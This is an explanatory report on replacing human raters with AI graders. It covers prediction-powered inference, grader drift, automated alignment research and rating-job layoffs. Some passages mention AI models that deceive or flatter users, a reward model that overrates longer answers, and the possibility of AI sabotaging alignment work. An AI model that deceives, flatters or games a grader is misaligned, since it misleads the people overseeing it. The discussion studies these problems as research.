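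Sometimes it is better to send no work to human raters. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) trained four small programs to detect hate speech on TikTok, using either human or AI labels. A large set of AI labels gave the best results with three of the programs, at about a tenth of the cost of human labels, while human labels did better with the fourth. With one of the three, $29 of AI labels led to a score of 0.77 out of 1, compared with 0.73 for $316 of human labels. This is good evidence that buying human labels by default can waste money, at least for a simple yes-or-no judgement.

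### Correcting many AI labels with a few human ones

To measure a model, a developer needs to know how far labeling errors shift the result, but it doesn't need to find every error. Prediction-powered inference is a statistical method for estimating that shift from a small random sample that people have also judged.

Suppose an AI grader judges 100,000 answers and passes 80% of them. Raters judge a random 1,000 of the same answers. Among those, the grader passed 90 answers that the raters failed, and failed 30 that the raters passed. It therefore passed 60 too many, or 6%. Subtracting this from 80% gives an estimate of 74%. In symbols, the corrected estimate is

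$$\hat{\theta} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}(y_j - f_j)$$

where *f* is the grader's verdict on an answer (1 for a pass and 0 for a fail), *y* is the rater's verdict, *N* is 100,000 and *n* is 1,000. The first term is the grader's pass rate, and the second is the average correction.

This estimate has a margin of error of about 2.1 percentage points. Without the grader, the same 1,000 ratings would give a margin of 2.7 points, and the developer would need about 1,650 ratings to reduce it to 2.1. The developer needs fewer ratings as the grader improves. If the grader made a third as many mistakes of each kind, 1,000 ratings with it would be as informative as more than 4,000 without it.

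Agnoli and colleagues made a similar correction when they checked whether Google's cited sources supported its summaries. They compared the software's verdicts with human ones on 100 statements and found 19 disagreements. In 16 of these, people found support where the software had found none, so the software's raw figure for supported statements was too low. After the correction, they estimated that sources supported 57% of the cited statements. If the 100 statements were a random sample, a simple correction based on them would have a margin of error of plus or minus about 8 percentage points.

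*Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) reports that an AI grader's probabilities can be more useful than its yes-or-no verdicts. If a grader assigns a 55% probability that one comment is hateful and 99% that another is, recording "yes" for both loses that difference. One of the paper's tests combined AI output for 2,974 comments with human labels for 300 of them to compare hate speech on different websites.

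The correction adjusts only the total and doesn't show which labels are wrong. In the example with 100,000 answers, about 12,000 of the grader's labels still differ from the ones raters would have given, and a reward model trained on the full set would learn from those 12,000 too. The method can therefore replace far more human work in measuring a model than in training one.

The correction can also go out of date. Suppose the grader passes 84% of a new model's answers. Subtracting the old correction of 6 points gives 78%, which looks like a 4-point improvement. But the new model writes longer answers, which this grader overrates, so the correction should now be 10 points. Raters would still approve 74% of the answers, so the model hasn't improved. The developer can only discover this by having people judge some of the new answers.

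### Whether some human judgement will always be necessary

The main argument for a lasting need for human raters is that a developer can find out how well an AI grader matches human judgement only by comparing the two. The match can change when the model, its use or the standard changes, so checking it again requires some fresh human judgement.

An AI grader might go on matching people's judgements for years, but the developer wouldn't know that without checking. Employees or clinicians could supply the judgements for that check instead of paid raters, and the argument doesn't establish how many are necessary. At $17 a comparison, Meta's largest weekly batch would cost $4.2 million, while checking a grader on 2,400 comparisons in each of twenty languages would cost about $800,000.

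Checkable tasks are an exception to the first premise. When a program marks the break-even sum, it checks the answer against the right number rather than human opinion, and it will still be correct in ten years. People have to decide that the sum is worth training on, but they don't need to keep confirming that 6,000 divided by 3 is 2,000. The argument covers less of a model's work if developers can turn more of that work into tasks like this.

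Evidence for all three kinds of change supports the second premise, that the match can change. Anthropic's reward model became less accurate on newer models' answers, the Brazilian rubric failed when applied to a Japanese user, and a revised guideline can reverse raters' choices. But a new grader alone doesn't require new human judgements, because anyone can test it on the 997 verdicts that Japanese physicians have already given, as long as the answers and criteria behind those verdicts still represent the work.

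Developers should measure how well a model grades instead of going by its general ability. Stronger graders should make fewer mistakes and perhaps need fewer checks, but this may not hold for a particular model. In Hisada and colleagues' test, GPT-6.1-Sol matched the physicians' verdicts least well of the nine graders, although it answered the medical questions better than Qwen3.8-27B, which matched them best. Graders that reasoned before answering generally did slightly worse than those that didn't. These results come from one test on 77 conversations, so they don't establish a rule.

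A grader could also become better than the raters. If it catches an omitted tax that 70% of raters miss, its low agreement with them counts in its favour, and comparing it with ordinary raters would mislead the developer. The developer would still need people to check the grader, but they would have to be specialists with more time or with AI critiques to help them. If even those specialists can't judge the work, fresh human verdicts won't show whether the grader is right.

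*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Anthropic, August 2026) is a harder test of automation, because it automates the work of the people who decide how to fix a model. It describes AI agents that invented training methods and data to reduce ten known faults, including deception and sycophancy. Their best methods worked on all ten without much harm to general ability. These methods also worked on tests the agents hadn't optimised for and on models up to 4.7 times as large.

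The project compared the agents with 28 experienced researchers, who each had up to eight hours. On deception, the agents closed 85% of what Anthropic calls the safety gap, and the researchers closed 20%. These figures exaggerate the difference in skill, because the agents could test and improve their methods while the researchers had only one attempt. Still, the agents did no better when they started from the researchers' ideas.

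This is strong evidence that people may not be needed to work out a fix once a fault has a good test. It is much weaker evidence about faults that nobody has described. For example, OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy before its sycophantic update, so agents like these would have had no test result to improve. Anthropic also checked the results with Petri, a tool that simulates hostile conversations, so part of the search for faults may become automatic too, although someone still has to decide whether what it finds is a fault.

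*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that automated alignment research could leave developers wrongly confident even if the AI isn't trying to sabotage it. Much of the work has no clear test of success, so the results could look convincing but contain errors that neither people nor AI notice. The paper doesn't measure how often this would happen. If it is right, developers would need better human judgement than they have now, not just more of the same kind of ratings.

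### What is happening to rating jobs

One view is that companies need raters only until the raters have taught an AI grader what people want, after which the grader takes over and the raters are let go. Another is that raters' work is moving to harder judgements, because each better model produces some new answers that only more skilled people can assess.

Slashdot's *Hundreds of Google AI Workers Were Fired Amid Fight Over Working Conditions* quotes 2025 reporting by WIRED that Google had laid off 200 people who rated and moderated its AI products through GlobalLogic. Many had a master's degree or a doctorate. Internal documents seen by WIRED suggested that GlobalLogic was using raters to train an automatic rating system meant to replace them.

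The documents are good evidence that someone intended to automate the work, but weaker evidence that the automation succeeded. GlobalLogic was still hiring at the time. The layoffs, which included workers with advanced degrees, also came during a dispute over pay and conditions, and some workers said the company had retaliated against people who complained. Some of the 200 may have lost their jobs to automation, but the reporting doesn't establish how many.

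In CBS News' *Workers are getting paid to teach AI how to do their jobs*, Mercor's Foody says that training AI agents will become the largest job category in the world. An executive at Handshake says these jobs are among the fastest-growing. Both companies make money by recruiting the workers, so their claims are partly advertising. Mercor's $20 billion valuation is better evidence because investors have risked money on it, though the investors may be wrong about how long demand will last.

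The vacancies, which include jobs for litigators and air traffic controllers, fit the shift towards specialists described earlier. But Mercor was also recruiting generalists to look for errors in AI search results, a job much like the one GlobalLogic's raters did.

Heavy spending on experts is compatible with either view, since a company might be buying tasks and criteria that it will need only once. Some of this work isn't rating. A cardiologist who writes a rubric, for example, sets criteria that a grader may apply to thousands of answers. To tell the two views apart, we would need to know how many paid hours go into judging answers, how many go into writing tasks and criteria, and how both change from one model to the next. The suppliers' claims to CBS don't separate the two kinds of work.

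Lambert, who doesn't sell rating services, expects AI feedback to take over a larger share of collecting preferences. Some of the harder work can also be automated. A language model drafted most of the Japanese criteria, but specialists still had to read all of the roughly 1,000, and two more physicians then checked the result.
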